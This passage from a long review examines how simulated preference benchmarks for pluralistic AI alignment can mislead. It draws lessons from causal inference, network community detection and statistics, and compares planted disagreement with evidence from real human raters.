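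Few people would rank 24 responses, so MoPLEx has a language model write extra responses and places them below all the ones people ranked. Li, Wang and colleagues prove that this makes the groups identifiable if there are at least k extra responses with distinct scores. However, nobody has judged the extra responses, and the proof treats the lengthened rankings as if the annotators had produced them. In the researchers' check with trained ranking models, just over 81% of the added responses scored below the existing ones, so the assumption is often right but far from always.

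On UltraFeedback, with four rating criteria as the groups, MoPLEx assigned 70.9% of rankings to the correct group. Three methods that use mixtures of Bradley–Terry models, including EM-DPO, scored about 27%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. With 12 PERSONA profiles as the groups, MoPLEx scored 57.1% and the others scored between 18% and 20%. These gains are large, but the groups were planted in both tests, and the researchers kept only the UltraFeedback prompts on which the four criteria gave different rankings.

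Removing the extra responses lowered MoPLEx's accuracy at predicting UltraFeedback rankings only from 75.0% to 70.7%, still above the 65.5% achieved by a single model for everyone. The theorem requires rankings of at least eight responses for four groups, but these rankings had only four. The language model probably partly compensated for the shorter rankings by using the text, which the theorem does not account for.

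### A pooled model can fit the total and miss every group

*Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment*, a position paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that pooled training hides this problem. Its main demonstration simulates two groups with opposing preferences over five attributes. The pooled model gave all five attributes weights close to zero. Its mean squared error was 0.008 for the whole population but 0.06 to 0.07 within the groups. If these errors refer to choice probabilities, predictions for members of either group were typically off by about 25 percentage points.

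A second simulation varied how much the groups differed. The ratio of within-group error to overall error rose from 1.08 when the groups did not differ to 4.32 when they differed most. A developer who looked only at the overall error would see little sign of the error within groups.

The evidence comes from planted data, so it can't show how large the gap is for real users. It also falls short of the paper's main claim, because a pooled model cannot represent two groups and would fail even on data that identified them perfectly. Showing that the data cannot identify the groups requires two different populations that produce the same data, as in the proofs by Saravanan and colleagues and Chidambaram and colleagues.

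The proposed remedy is a disclosure standard for research on pluralistic alignment. Researchers would state which subgroups their data contain, report their inferences about preferences within each one, with uncertainty, estimate how much the data leave undetermined, and show how their conclusions change under different assumptions about the mix of groups. The last item is especially useful when a quantity is not identifiable, because two methods can then fit the data equally well but report different groups, and the choice between them depends entirely on their designers' assumptions.

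### Perfectly consistent users remove the problem

Most of the planted users described earlier never change their minds, and designers often delete the comparisons on which a user is indifferent. In the terms of Saravanan and colleagues, α is then 0 and τ is as large as the vote allows. In UF-P-2, which has one helpfulness user and one honesty user, τ is 1 on every comparison. A 50–50 vote there can only come from disagreement between the users, because the designers excluded inconsistency and indifference.

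When a benchmark's users are perfectly consistent, a method that treats every disagreement as a sign of hidden groups will be right every time. On real votes, the same method might sort people who voted at random into groups, or personalise a chatbot for people who saw no difference between the responses. A high score on perfectly consistent users is therefore no evidence that a method can separate disagreement from inconsistency.

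Designers can build the problem of telling disagreement from inconsistency into planted data by also simulating people who waver and people who don't care. The simulated users in the EM-DPO test, for example, answered with some randomness.

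## What have other sciences learned about testing methods on simulated data?

A simulation can give misleading results if its users are perfectly consistent. Researchers in causal inference, network science and statistics have tested methods on simulated data for decades and have documented several other problems with such tests. Some of their remedies also turned out to be flawed.

### When the generator suits the method

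Nobody can directly observe how much a treatment helps a particular patient, because each patient either gets the treatment or doesn't. Researchers who develop methods for estimating such effects therefore often simulate the outcomes, so that they know each patient's outcome both with and without the treatment.

One standard test, IHDP, uses 25 real characteristics of 747 children from the Infant Health and Development Program, a randomised trial of specialist child care for premature babies. It replaces the children's real results with results generated by formulas. A child's expected result is a weighted sum of the characteristics with the extra care, and an exponential function of nearly the same sum without it.

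The researchers who introduced TARNet, a neural network, reported that its average error on IHDP was 0.88, against 3.8 for causal forest, a method based on decision trees that was already in use in real studies. Curth, Svensson and colleagues, in *Really Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, asked why the gap was so large. (CATE is the conditional average treatment effect, or the average effect for people with given characteristics.)

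The exponential was part of the answer, because tree-based methods predict a child's result by averaging over similar children. This works badly at the edge of the data, where an exponential curve is steepest. Causal forest also estimates the treatment effect directly, instead of estimating both outcomes and subtracting. This helps when the effect is simpler than the outcomes, but in IHDP the effect contains the exponential too.

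The scoring added to the gap. Across 100 simulated datasets, the spread of the treatment effect among children ranged from 0.04 to 51.51. The few datasets with a huge spread dominated the average error, and causal forest did worst on them. Those datasets were also the least realistic, because the care greatly harmed some children in them, whereas the real trial had found a benefit.

Curth and colleagues then changed one formula, adding the exponential term to the treated outcome as well, so that it cancelled out and the treatment effect became a simple weighted sum. Causal forest now performed best throughout, and almost all the other conclusions about which methods were better also reversed.

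*Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* (Curth and van der Schaar, 2021), an earlier version of the work, also examined a benchmark called ACIC2016. The error of one tree-based method on this benchmark often varied more between repeated runs of the same setting than the errors of different tree-based methods did within a run. Curth and colleagues recommend comparing methods that differ in only one respect and stating which of them a benchmark is likely to favour.

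Fitting a simulation to real data seems like a way to avoid arbitrary formulas. *Mostly Harmless Simulations?* (Advani, Kitagawa and Słoczyński, 2018) tested whether researchers can use such simulations to choose an estimator for the original data. It tried two designs. In the placebo design, researchers take people who were not treated, label some of them as treated, and check which estimator comes closest to the true effect of zero. In the structured design, they estimate the distributions of the real data and draw artificial people from them.

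Advani and colleagues first tested both designs on artificial data by using them to choose between two estimators. Choosing at random would pick the better estimator half the time, but the placebo design picked it in 1.9% of 1,000 samples and the structured design in 3.0%. In the original data, results varied more among treated people than among untreated people, and neither design reproduced this difference. When Advani and colleagues removed the difference from the original data, the success rates rose to 97.6% and 100%.

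They also used data from National Supported Work, an American job-training programme of the 1970s. The programme selected trainees at random from eligible people, so the experiment gives a good estimate of its effect on earnings, $1,794. Advani and colleagues drew 1,000 samples, each combining 100 trainees with 1,900 people from a general population survey, and ran seven estimators on them. The table shows how much larger the chosen estimator's error was, on average, than the smallest error among the seven. Bias is the error that remains after averaging over many samples, while mean squared error also counts how much estimates vary between samples. The bootstrap redraws samples from the data at hand.

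| How the estimator was chosen | Extra bias | Extra mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo simulation | 3,067% | 18% |
| Structured simulation | 3,766% | 16% |
| Bootstrap | 1,000% | 8% |
| At random | 1,184% | 142% |

The percentages for bias are so large partly because the best estimator's bias was only $16. Using the two simulations to choose an estimator led to about $490 and $600 of extra bias, compared with about $190 for choosing at random. The simulations did help to reduce mean squared error, but the bootstrap reduced it more and requires fewer decisions. On data constructed to satisfy an assumption that all seven estimators share, however, the structured simulation was better than the bootstrap for choosing an estimator with low mean squared error. Advani and colleagues advise researchers to run several estimators and compare the results.

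Planted preference data probably have the same risks. LoRe and PersonalLLM both treat a user's taste as a weighted sum, so a small change to the simulated users, such as adding some who like humour only in casual conversations, could change which method performs best. Simulated users fitted to a real dataset would also lack any feature the fitted model leaves out, such as differences in how consistently people answer.

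### When the data give the answer away

Researchers use causal discovery methods to infer from observations which variables cause which. To test a method, they generate a random causal network, simulate data from it, and check whether the method can recover the network's links and their directions. Each simulated variable is typically a weighted sum of its causes plus random noise.

Suppose A causes B and B causes C, both with a weight of 1.5, and each variable has added noise with variance 1. A then has a variance of 1, B has 1.5² × 1 + 1 = 3.25, and C has 1.5² × 3.25 + 1 ≈ 8.3. Sorting the variables by variance gives the causal order without any causal reasoning.

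Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, showed that the variances of variables can reveal their causal order in commonly used simulations. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a network of arrows without loops.) They defined varsortability as the share of causal paths that run from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. A value of 0.5 means variance is uninformative about the order, while 1 means that sorting the variables by variance recovers the whole order. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in their simulated networks but only 0.57 in a real dataset on protein signalling.

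To see how much this mattered, Reisach and colleagues wrote a deliberately naive method that sorts the variables by variance and then uses a standard regression technique to decide which arrows to keep. It matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two much more sophisticated algorithms with excellent published results. They then rescaled every variable to a variance of 1. This shouldn't affect the answer, since causes don't depend on whether we measure distances in metres or yards. But NOTEARS and one version of GOLEM did far worse on the rescaled data. The algorithms also showed no consistent advantage on the protein data.

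Rescaling doesn't fully fix the problem, because it leaves correlations unchanged and they also hold clues to the causal order. In the example above, the correlation rises from 0.83 between A and B to 0.94 between B and C because noise makes up a smaller part of each successive variable. *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* (2023) describes a method that uses a related clue, namely how well all the other variables together predict each one.

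*Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (2024) therefore proposes rescaling each variable while the data are being generated, before it influences the next one. This removes the pattern in variances and largely removes the related clue from networks with few arrows. However, *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025) reports that the clue reappears in reverse in denser networks, and proposes a different way of drawing the weights.

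Other researchers measure the clue and report it. *Composable Causality* (2026), which presents a toolkit for testing methods on data collected over time, reports an average varsortability of 0.93 in its own raw benchmark. Sorting by variance scored 0.93 on F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, while an established algorithm scored 0.99. The toolkit now records varsortability for every dataset it generates. It also includes the sorting method, a control that puts the variables in random order, and rescaled versions of the data.

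*Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026) questions whether the clue is a defect. It cites real-world evidence of high varsortability and suggests that methods could rely on it as an explicit assumption. That is reasonable for researchers who have grounds to expect the pattern in their own data. But a benchmark should still disclose it, because otherwise readers can't tell whether a method scored well by finding causes or by sorting variances.

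Planted preferences can contain similar clues, such as the rewritten answers that always win in PERSONA. UF-P-4 may have a subtler one, because it leaves out pairs that tie on the score a user cares about, so which pairs appear in a user's history depends on that score. A method might be able to infer the user's type from the pairs alone, and researchers could check this by rerunning it with the picks hidden.

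### When there is more than one right answer

Network researchers also test their methods on real networks, using recorded facts about the members to define the correct groups. A famous example is a karate club of 34 members that split into two factions after a political dispute. A method usually counts as successful if it recovers the factions from records of who socialised with whom.

Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, measured how well the stochastic block model fitted many different ways of dividing the club in two. Two very different divisions stood out. One was close to the factions, and the other, which fitted better, separated leaders from followers.

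A version of the model that allows for people having different numbers of contacts gives a result closer to the factions. If the factions are the right answer, this version is the better method. But if the researcher who studied the club had recorded only who its officers were, the original model might have looked better on the same network.

The faction labels aren't entirely reliable either. One member supported the club's president but joined the instructor's faction because he was two weeks away from his black belt exam and would otherwise have had to start again as a novice. Most algorithms place him with the president's group, where he had more friends, and this counts as an error.

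When a community detection method fails to reproduce a network's recorded labels, the method may have performed badly, the labels may be unrelated to the links or describe a different division from the one the method found, or the network may have no detectable groups. Such mismatches are common. *Community detection in networks* (2014) compared detected groups with recorded ones across a collection of real networks and found a poor match for every method it tested.

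Even a good match can mislead researchers if it makes them stop looking for other structure. The political blogs mentioned earlier divide neatly into liberals and conservatives, but Peel and colleagues cite analyses in which splitting each side further describes the network better.

Peel and colleagues test whether labels are related to a network's links by shuffling the labels among the members many times and checking whether the real labels describe the network better than the shuffled ones. In data from a law firm, several of five recorded attributes passed this test, so there was no special reason to treat any one of them as the true grouping. They also developed a method that starts from the recorded labels and gradually lets members change groups, which shows whether the detected groups refine the labels or represent a separate division.

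They also prove that any network could have come from more than one combination of groups and linking rule, so the links alone can't determine which one produced it. The detection thresholds described earlier avoid this problem because they are derived for a particular linking rule.

Their no-free-lunch theorem shows that every community detection method has the same average accuracy over all possible problems, if each problem is weighted equally. A method that beats a rival on some problems must therefore lose to it on others. The theorem measures accuracy by adjusted mutual information, which is the agreement between two groupings beyond what chance would produce.

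This is less discouraging than it sounds, because the average gives absurd linking rules the same weight as plausible ones. Peel and colleagues stress that one method can still be best for a restricted class of problems, such as certain kinds of social network. But choosing that class requires assumptions about the data, as *An Exact No Free Lunch Theorem for Community Detection* (2019) points out. *Evaluating Overfit and Underfit in Models of Network Community Structure* (2018) therefore compares when each of 16 methods reports groups that are only noise and when it misses real ones, rather than looking for an overall winner.

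The theorem also limits what planted networks can show. *Benchmark graphs for testing community detection algorithms* (Lancichinetti, Fortunato and Radicchi, 2008) introduced the LFR benchmark because earlier artificial networks were too uniform to resemble real ones. LFR plants communities of very different sizes and gives members very different numbers of links. According to *Community detection algorithms* (2009), most methods do very well on an older, simpler benchmark, and LFR makes their limits easier to see. LFR doesn't depend on recorded labels, because its groups are planted, but a ranking of methods on it is a reliable guide only to networks that resemble it.

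Semi-synthetic preference data may also have more than one right answer. Pick-a-Filter keeps people's own choices between images, so its users could differ over something like realism or composition as well as the planted tints. A method that found one of these other divisions instead would score badly, even though it had learned something true about the users.

### When researchers choose the settings

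In *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022) invented a method called AINET to show how easily a simulation can make a method look better than it is. AINET modifies the elastic net, an established regression technique, in a way that sounds sensible but that they did not expect to help. They first ran a preregistered simulation study with 128 scenarios, in which AINET performed almost identically to the elastic net and no better than plain logistic regression.

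They then set out to make AINET look good. First they changed the simulated data so that only a few variables mattered and one effect was non-linear, and AINET began to beat logistic regression in some conditions. AINET was still barely better than the elastic net, so they dropped the elastic net from the comparison. Finally, they reported only the conditions with few cases of the outcome per variable, which favoured AINET and made a useless modification look better than established methods.

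Every step had a plausible justification. For example, dropping competing methods could be justified because the remaining ones still included a simpler method, a more flexible one and a comparable one, and because journals ask authors to be concise. Pawel and colleagues don't accuse other researchers of doing this on purpose. Simulations are easy to rerun, and people who hope their method works can easily find reasons to prefer the version in which it does.

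In *Over-optimistic evaluation and reporting of novel cluster algorithms*, Ullmann, Beer and colleagues (2022) did something similar with Rock, a real clustering algorithm whose developers agreed to the exercise. Rock seemed promising at first, but later studies found that it did not generally outperform its competitors. Ullmann and colleagues could make it look superior by choosing favourable datasets, tuning its parameters or selecting weaker competitors. With simulated data, researchers can even search for a favourable random seed, the number that determines which random data are generated. Tuning is a particular problem in clustering because researchers often tune an algorithm using the true groups, which its eventual users won't know.

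*Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (2022) tested four methods on study designs other than their own, and three of them did worse. It attributes this to researchers choosing designs that suit their method and refining the method until it suits the design.

Ullmann and colleagues cite a more encouraging study of methods for processing molecular data. New methods did worse in later neutral comparisons than in the papers that introduced them, but they still beat more than half of their paired competitors. Results were worse for recommender systems, which, like pluralistic alignment methods, predict individual tastes. When researchers tuned simple older algorithms as carefully as new deep-learning ones, most of the new ones no longer outperformed them.

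Statisticians now recommend several safeguards. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) calls for comparisons by researchers with no stake in the result. Van Mechelen, Boulesteix and colleagues offer guidance on benchmarking clustering methods in *Benchmarking in cluster analysis* (2018). Pawel and colleagues recommend registering simulation plans, though they admit that researchers could run a simulation before registering the plan.

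People who design planted preference benchmarks or test methods on them have just as much freedom. For example, running PAL with two prototypes on data with two planted groups resembles tuning with the true groups, because a developer wouldn't know how many groups real users form. This suggests that published scores on these benchmarks are somewhat optimistic, though it doesn't show that anyone picked settings to flatter a method.

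### Why these fields still simulate

The critics of these benchmarks still want to use simulation. Peel and colleagues object to recorded labels, but they write that performance can be measured objectively only with synthetic data. In treatment-effect research, there are few alternatives that use real data. Curth and colleagues discuss a benchmark built on pairs of twins, with each twin's outcome standing in for what would have happened to the other. The outcomes are real, but such pairs are rarely available, and researchers cannot vary the size or form of the effect to see what a method depends on.

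Simulation made it possible to expose many of the problems described here. Curth and colleagues changed a formula to show that IHDP favoured certain methods, and Reisach and colleagues changed only the scale of the variables to show what NOTEARS relied on. Both groups knew the right answer, so they could measure the effect of their change exactly.

Simulation can also show that a method is flawed. If a method fails on data that satisfy its own assumptions, and the signal is strong enough for another method to find, the data don't explain the failure. In the earlier personalisation example, with 20 answers per user and ten judges per comparison, two opposed groups with 75% adherence are far above the labels-only threshold. A method that sorts those users no better than chance is missing groups that could be found from the picks alone.

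## How does real disagreement differ from planted disagreement?

Success on planted data matters in practice only if real people disagree in a similar way. Most planted users have sharply different tastes and never change their minds. Researchers have started to measure how far this is true of real people, and their results suggest that planted benchmarks often exaggerate how much people's tastes differ and how stable those tastes are.

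### Two planted datasets and a human one

Dong and colleagues measured disagreement in P-Soups, PersonalLLM and the TL;DR summaries with their original human labels. For PersonalLLM, they treated eight reward models as the users. For TL;DR, they used the five annotators who had judged the most summaries.

| | P-Soups | PersonalLLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the picks | Planted | Planted | People |
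| Users | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Comparisons with any disagreement | 100% | 87% | 49% |
| Comparisons where at least 30% of users oppose the majority | 98% | 16% | 27% |
| Each user's agreement with the majority vote | 51–59% | 33–93% | 81–87% |
| Users' consistency | Perfect | Perfect | Unknown |

The five human annotators were unanimous on about half of the comparisons, which almost never happened in P-Soups. PersonalLLM is less extreme, because usually only one or two of its eight users dissented. But one of its users sided with the majority only a third of the time, much less often than any of the human annotators.

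Random voting provides a baseline for the figures on agreement with the majority. If each person's own vote counts towards the majority, five people voting at random would agree with it 69% of the time, and six would do so 66% of the time (counting ties as half). The P-Soups users agree with the majority less often than that. Dong and colleagues mention noise as a possible reason, but noise alone would have produced more agreement, so the opposed tastes built into the dataset are a better explanation.

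The disagreement in TL;DR, however, might not reflect different tastes at all. If all five annotators judged every pair, their votes split 5–0 on 51% of pairs, 4–1 on 22% and 3–2 on 27%. Five annotators with identical tastes would produce almost the same splits (51%, 23% and 26%) if they found 40% of the pairs a toss-up and picked the better summary 96% of the time on the rest. A personalised reward model would have no differences in taste to learn from these five people, even though they disagree on about half of the comparisons.

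### Room for personalisation

Dong and colleagues define the room for personalisation as the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and the limit set by people's consistency. If a pooled model predicts 70% of choices and people's inconsistency limits any model to 85%, personalisation can add at most 15 percentage points. With planted users who always choose consistently, the limit rises to 100%.

Asking people the same question twice helps to locate the limit on how accurately a model can predict their answers. If they repeat 68% of their answers, the limit is between 68% and 80%. It is 80% if they pick their favourite 80% of the time in every comparison, because a model that knows their favourites is right that often. It is 68% if they have firm views on 36% of comparisons and flip coins on the rest, because a model can predict all of the firm answers but only half of the coin flips.

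Dong and colleagues suggest that human consistency probably doesn't exceed 0.9, citing Cronbach's alpha, a statistic for which psychologists like to see values of 0.7 to 0.9. But Cronbach's alpha measures how well the items in a questionnaire agree with each other, not how often people repeat a choice, so it is only a loose guide.

The table gives the percentage accuracy of the eight methods with the largest training sets. The retrieval method gives a language model three of the user's earlier choices on similar prompts.

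| Method | P-Soups | PersonalLLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on other data | 51 | 62 | 65 |
| Pooled model | 49 | 74 | 64 |
| Pooled model that also sees a user ID | 50 | 72 | 61 |
| Retrieval | 48 | 51 | 49 |
| VPL | 62 | 74 | 64 |
| GPO | 51 | 81 | 59 |
| Separate model for each user | 80 | 86 | 62 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 86 | 88 | 68 |

The best method beat the pooled model by 37 points on P-Soups, 14 on PersonalLLM and 4 on TL;DR. The choice of method also mattered much less on the human data. Retrieval was near chance on every dataset. Among the other methods, the gap between the best and worst was 37 points on P-Soups, 26 on PersonalLLM and 9 on TL;DR. Training a separate model for each user, which worked well on the planted data, was slightly worse than pooling on TL;DR. A reward model that had never seen the TL;DR data beat every method except one.

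Dong and colleagues conclude that the gains are larger where there is more room for personalisation. Their results fit that conclusion, but they cover only three datasets, and the definition of room for personalisation has a weakness. A pooled model can score badly because users differ or because it has failed to learn what they share. On TL;DR, always siding with the majority would be right about 85% of the time, while the pooled model was right 64% of the time. Most of its errors therefore concern preferences that the annotators largely shared, and a better pooled model could fix more of them than personalisation could.

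TL;DR is a narrow test, with five annotators judging summaries. It also has no one like PersonalLLM's unusual user, who gained the most from personalisation. The pooled model predicted 35% of that user's picks, and a separate model predicted 71%. An average over five people who mostly agree can't show how much personalisation would help someone with rare tastes.

Planted disagreement may also exaggerate the side effects of personalisation. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that scored 92% on a standard safety test and trained it separately for each user. Its safety score fell to 82% after training on P-Soups and 88% after training on PersonalLLM, but was 93% after training on TL;DR. They call such losses a "personalization tax". But a single model trained on all P-Soups users together fell even further, to 70%, so the loss on that dataset seems to come mainly from learning its contradictory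 labels.

### How steady are people's choices?

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use memory, offers some direct evidence on how consistently people judge responses. Its 87 participants compared pairs of responses and rated one as "much better", "slightly better" or about the same as the other. Ten of them came back three days later and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. The "slightly better" picks were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones.

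Ten people are too few to estimate a general rate of consistency, but the difference between strong and weak preferences matters. A two-button interface records both the same way, so a dataset of ordinary comparisons mixes stable choices with unstable ones. Dropping the weak preferences gives a cleaner test but also makes people look more like planted users.

Many apparent disagreements involve someone who has no preference. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), human judges compared research ideas and could declare a tie. Two judges gave the same verdict 44% of the time and picked opposite sides 10% of the time. In the other 46%, one judge had a preference and the other declared a tie. If the judges had been forced to choose and had flipped a coin for ties, they would have picked opposite sides at least 33% of the time. A method that treated all those opposite votes as differences in taste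 would badly overestimate how much the judges disagreed.

Inconsistency can also make individuals look more different than they are. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) asked people to choose between hiring processes, some run by AI alone and some with human involvement. For each of 1,911 respondents, it calculated how much more often they chose the processes that involved people. These scores had a standard deviation of 0.30, but each person had made only eight choices, and a simulation in which everyone had the same preference produced a standard deviation of 0.27.

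Because variances add, about four-fifths of the observed variance would appear even if all respondents had identical preferences. The scores were positive for 77% of respondents. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, about 21% would fail to be positive even if everyone had the same preference, so the remaining 23% are weak evidence of a minority who don't value human involvement. The topic is far from chatbot responses, but researchers could run the same simulation as a null control on any preference dataset with short histories.

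### Do people form groups at all?

If we could remove all the inconsistency and people still differed, they might fall into distinct groups, as most planted users do, or lie along a continuum with no natural place to divide them. Methods that look for groups will often report groups in either case.

A mixture model assumes that a population consists of several classes, each with a bell-shaped distribution, and finds the classes that best fit the data. If most people like slightly longer answers and a few like much longer ones, with every degree in between, one bell curve fits badly because the distribution has a long tail. Two overlapping curves fit better, with a large one covering most people and a small one covering the tail. The model then divides people into moderates and enthusiasts, even though their preferences vary continuously.

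Bauer and Curran used simulated data on how people change over time to demonstrate the problem. They drew everyone from a single population with skewed outcomes, and the usual measures of fit still favoured more than one class. In a reply, *Statistical and Substantive Checking in Growth Mixture Modeling*, Muthén agrees that the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) can't distinguish a single skewed population from several classes. Researchers often use the BIC, which scores a model on how well it fits the data with a penalty for complexity, to choose the number of classes.

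Muthén argues that better tests can help. One such test compares the skewness of the data with the skewness that the fitted classes would produce. On strongly skewed data from a single population, it rejected the false two-class model essentially every time with 600 people and 67% to 77% of the time with 200. But when the skew was mild, even 600 people were not enough.

Groups and continua are also hard to tell apart for a mathematical reason. Muthén points out that a model with k − 1 continuous dimensions can perfectly reproduce the covariances that k classes generate, so one dimension is enough for two groups. The text-based detection threshold described earlier has the same limitation, because it concerns whether users vary unusually much along some direction. Two opposed groups produce such variation, but so do people spread evenly along that direction with the same variance. A dataset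 above the threshold can therefore show that people differ without showing whether they form groups.

### What psychologists and choice modellers found

Psychologists have studied for decades whether human traits come in categories or degrees. Their taxometric methods look for signs of a category in how several measurements of a trait vary together. In the modern version, researchers simulate two datasets matched to the real data, one with categories and one with a continuum, and see which the real data resemble more. An index from 0 to 1 summarises the result, with values below 0.45 favouring a continuum and values above 0.55 favouring categories.

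*Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 317 findings that used this index. About 76% favoured a continuum, 17% favoured categories and the rest were ambiguous. The evidence for a continuum was strong for normal personality, among other areas, and no area as a whole clearly supported categories. Among 185 findings that did not use the index, 58% favoured categories, but Haslam and colleagues infer that many of these were spurious. The review doesn't cover tastes in chatbot responses, but it makes a continuum the more plausible starting assumption.

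Haslam and colleagues also describe how the choice of participants can create false categories. Researchers may combine two very different samples, or take the two extremes of one sample and discard everybody in between. Designers of planted benchmarks do something similar on purpose when they reject invented users who resemble each other. This makes sense for testing recovery, but it creates a gap between groups, which real populations may not have.

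A method that assumes people fall into groups can still be useful when they don't. *An Empirical Comparison of Logit Choice Models* (Andrews, Ainslie and Currim, 2002) simulated households' shopping choices and compared models that sort households into segments with models that give them continuously varying tastes. The continuous models fitted the data better, but the two kinds predicted new choices about equally well, except when each household had made only a few purchases. In that case, the continuous models performed very poorly.

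Preference datasets often record only a few choices per user, so a few prototypes, as in PAL, may be a sensible approximation even if real tastes vary continuously. *Observations on the Use of Growth Mixture Models in Psychological Research* (2008) similarly says that classes in psychology often approximate a continuum, which can be useful or problematic. Approximate groups would be fine for predicting a user's next choice, but they would be misleading if a developer used them to report that, say, 18% of users belong to a minority whose interests need protection, because the group's boundary, and hence the percentage, would be arbitrary.

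### Evidence from preferences about AI

For the survey behind Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues wrote a balanced response and two responses expressing opposite values for each of 60 everyday prompts. Most of the prompts concerned two contrasts from research on global values: traditional versus secular values, and an emphasis on security versus self-expression. Each of 15,000 people in five countries saw 20 prompts and picked their favorite from these three responses and an ordinary chatbot answer.

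The researchers scored each pick as 0 for one side, 1 for the opposing side and 0.5 for the balanced response, then averaged each person's scores. The distribution of these averages had a single peak near the midpoint, with a substantial share of people well to either side. This looks more like a continuum than two camps.

The result doesn't rule out weakly separated groups, however. Each person probably answered about seven prompts on each contrast. If we ignore the balanced option, seven answers per person would show two equal camps as two clear peaks at 80% adherence, but as a single peak at 60%.

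Other studies report classes or categories that are easy to mistake for groups of people. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) sorted survey respondents into four classes according to which ethical principles they wanted AI systems to follow. It chose four because the four-class model had a lower BIC than the models with three or five. As Muthén's argument implies, that comparison can't show whether the classes are real groups or divisions of a continuum.

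*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) found 21 categories of preference that seem to cover most of people's reasons for choosing one response over another. When 50 people judged 20 pairs each, they gave a reason outside these categories only 8% of the time. But everyone can share these preferences to varying degrees, so the categories describe people without dividing them into types, as height and weight do. If real tastes have this structure, weighted users such as PersonalLLM's model them better than two opposed groups do.

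### Responses too alike to disagree about

Real datasets can also understate how much people differ, because a choice between responses reveals a preference only if the responses differ in a way that matters to the person choosing. Zhang and colleagues gave the same prompts to 21 language models and found that their English answers leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression. The range of values in the models' answers matched only 41% of people's scores.

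Sampling several answers from one model did little to help. A typical set of four had a 15% chance of including at least one traditional answer and a 30% chance of including at least one that emphasised security. Someone who wanted a traditional answer would usually have had to choose among four secular ones, so their choice would have reflected something else, such as length or clarity.

This affects PRISM as well, even though its responses came from 21 different models. Four common ways of adapting a chatbot learned neither contrast well from PRISM's original responses. They did much better when Zhang and colleagues asked a single model to write four responses that represented diverse values. This request raised the chance that the four included a traditional answer to 60%, and one that emphasised security to 53%. The researchers collected the responses for Community Alignment in the same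 way.

A small gain from personalisation on a dataset like PRISM could therefore mean that people want much the same thing, or that they want different things that the available responses didn't offer. The distinction matters to developers because, in the second case, writing new responses for each user might help much more than choosing among similar ones.

P-Soups has the opposite bias because a language model wrote its responses to suit opposed tastes. Zhang and colleagues also curated the survey's responses to differ in values, so people probably disagreed about them more than they would about ordinary chatbot answers. How much people disagree therefore depends partly on the responses, in human data as well as planted data.

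### How much demographics explain

Designers often define planted groups by characteristics such as age or politics. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how much such characteristics affect people's judgements. They had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate a model's responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness. The model had no safety filtering.

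About three people rated each response, and their ratings on a given quality differed 85% of the time. Ali and colleagues see this as proof that conflicting preferences are fundamental, but ratings on a five-point scale can differ about this often even when people share the same opinion. Suppose three people have the same opinion of every response, and each gives it a 4 half the time, a 3 a quarter of the time and a 5 a quarter of the time. Their ratings would differ on 84% of responses.

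The demographic differences are better evidence of real disagreement. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. Percentages from this kind of statistical model normally refer to odds. If these do, then when half of women give a response at least a certain toxicity rating, about 45% of otherwise similar men do. That difference is far smaller than the one between planted groups that always pick opposite responses.

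The characteristics that affected ratings also varied by question. Gender affected toxicity and stereotyping ratings, politics and ethnicity affected ratings of emotional awareness and sensitivity, and only age affected helpfulness ratings. A planted user typically has one group label that determines every choice, but these people would belong to different groups depending on what they were judging.

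Members of the same group often disagreed too. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity within groups using Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. Someone's group is therefore a poor guide to how they will rate a particular response. However, these figures don't show how much of the disagreement within groups comes from stable differences in taste and how much from inconsistent rating.

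When the researchers trained seven language models on different groups' ratings, the models behaved differently. Using women's ratings instead of men's lowered the toxicity score of the models' answers by 0.035. But keeping everyone's ratings instead of taking a majority vote lowered it by 0.084, so the handling of disagreement mattered more than the raters' gender.

People's descriptions of their own tastes are also a limited guide to how they rate responses. Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what 1,396 PRISM participants said mattered to them with how they rated 29,347 responses. People who prioritised a quality favoured models that others perceived as strong on it, but they did not favour responses that scored higher on measurable text features used as proxies for it. A planted user whose profile asks for concise answers can pick the shorter one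 every time, but a real person who asks for concise answers may not just mean shorter ones.

### Do role-played personas flatten people?

Benchmarks such as PERSONA use language models to simulate users, which should produce richer preferences than a rule about length. But the model may simulate only a typical member of each group and lose the variation within it. For instance, a simulated conservative might always give the most common answer among conservatives.

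Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, found a related kind of flattening, in which simulated users were hard to tell apart. They collected three months of activity by 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, and asked language models to predict what each user would do next. They described each user's behaviour by how often they took 19 kinds of action, such as liking, sharing or buying. For real users, the variation within one person's history was 0.29 times the variation between people. For simulated users, the ratio was 0.7 to 0.87.

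The simulated users also liked and bought things more often than the real users did, and they rarely got as angry with customer service. The study used models from 2025, so newer ones may do better. It compared individuals without looking inside demographic groups. Watching videos is also quite different from judging chatbot responses.

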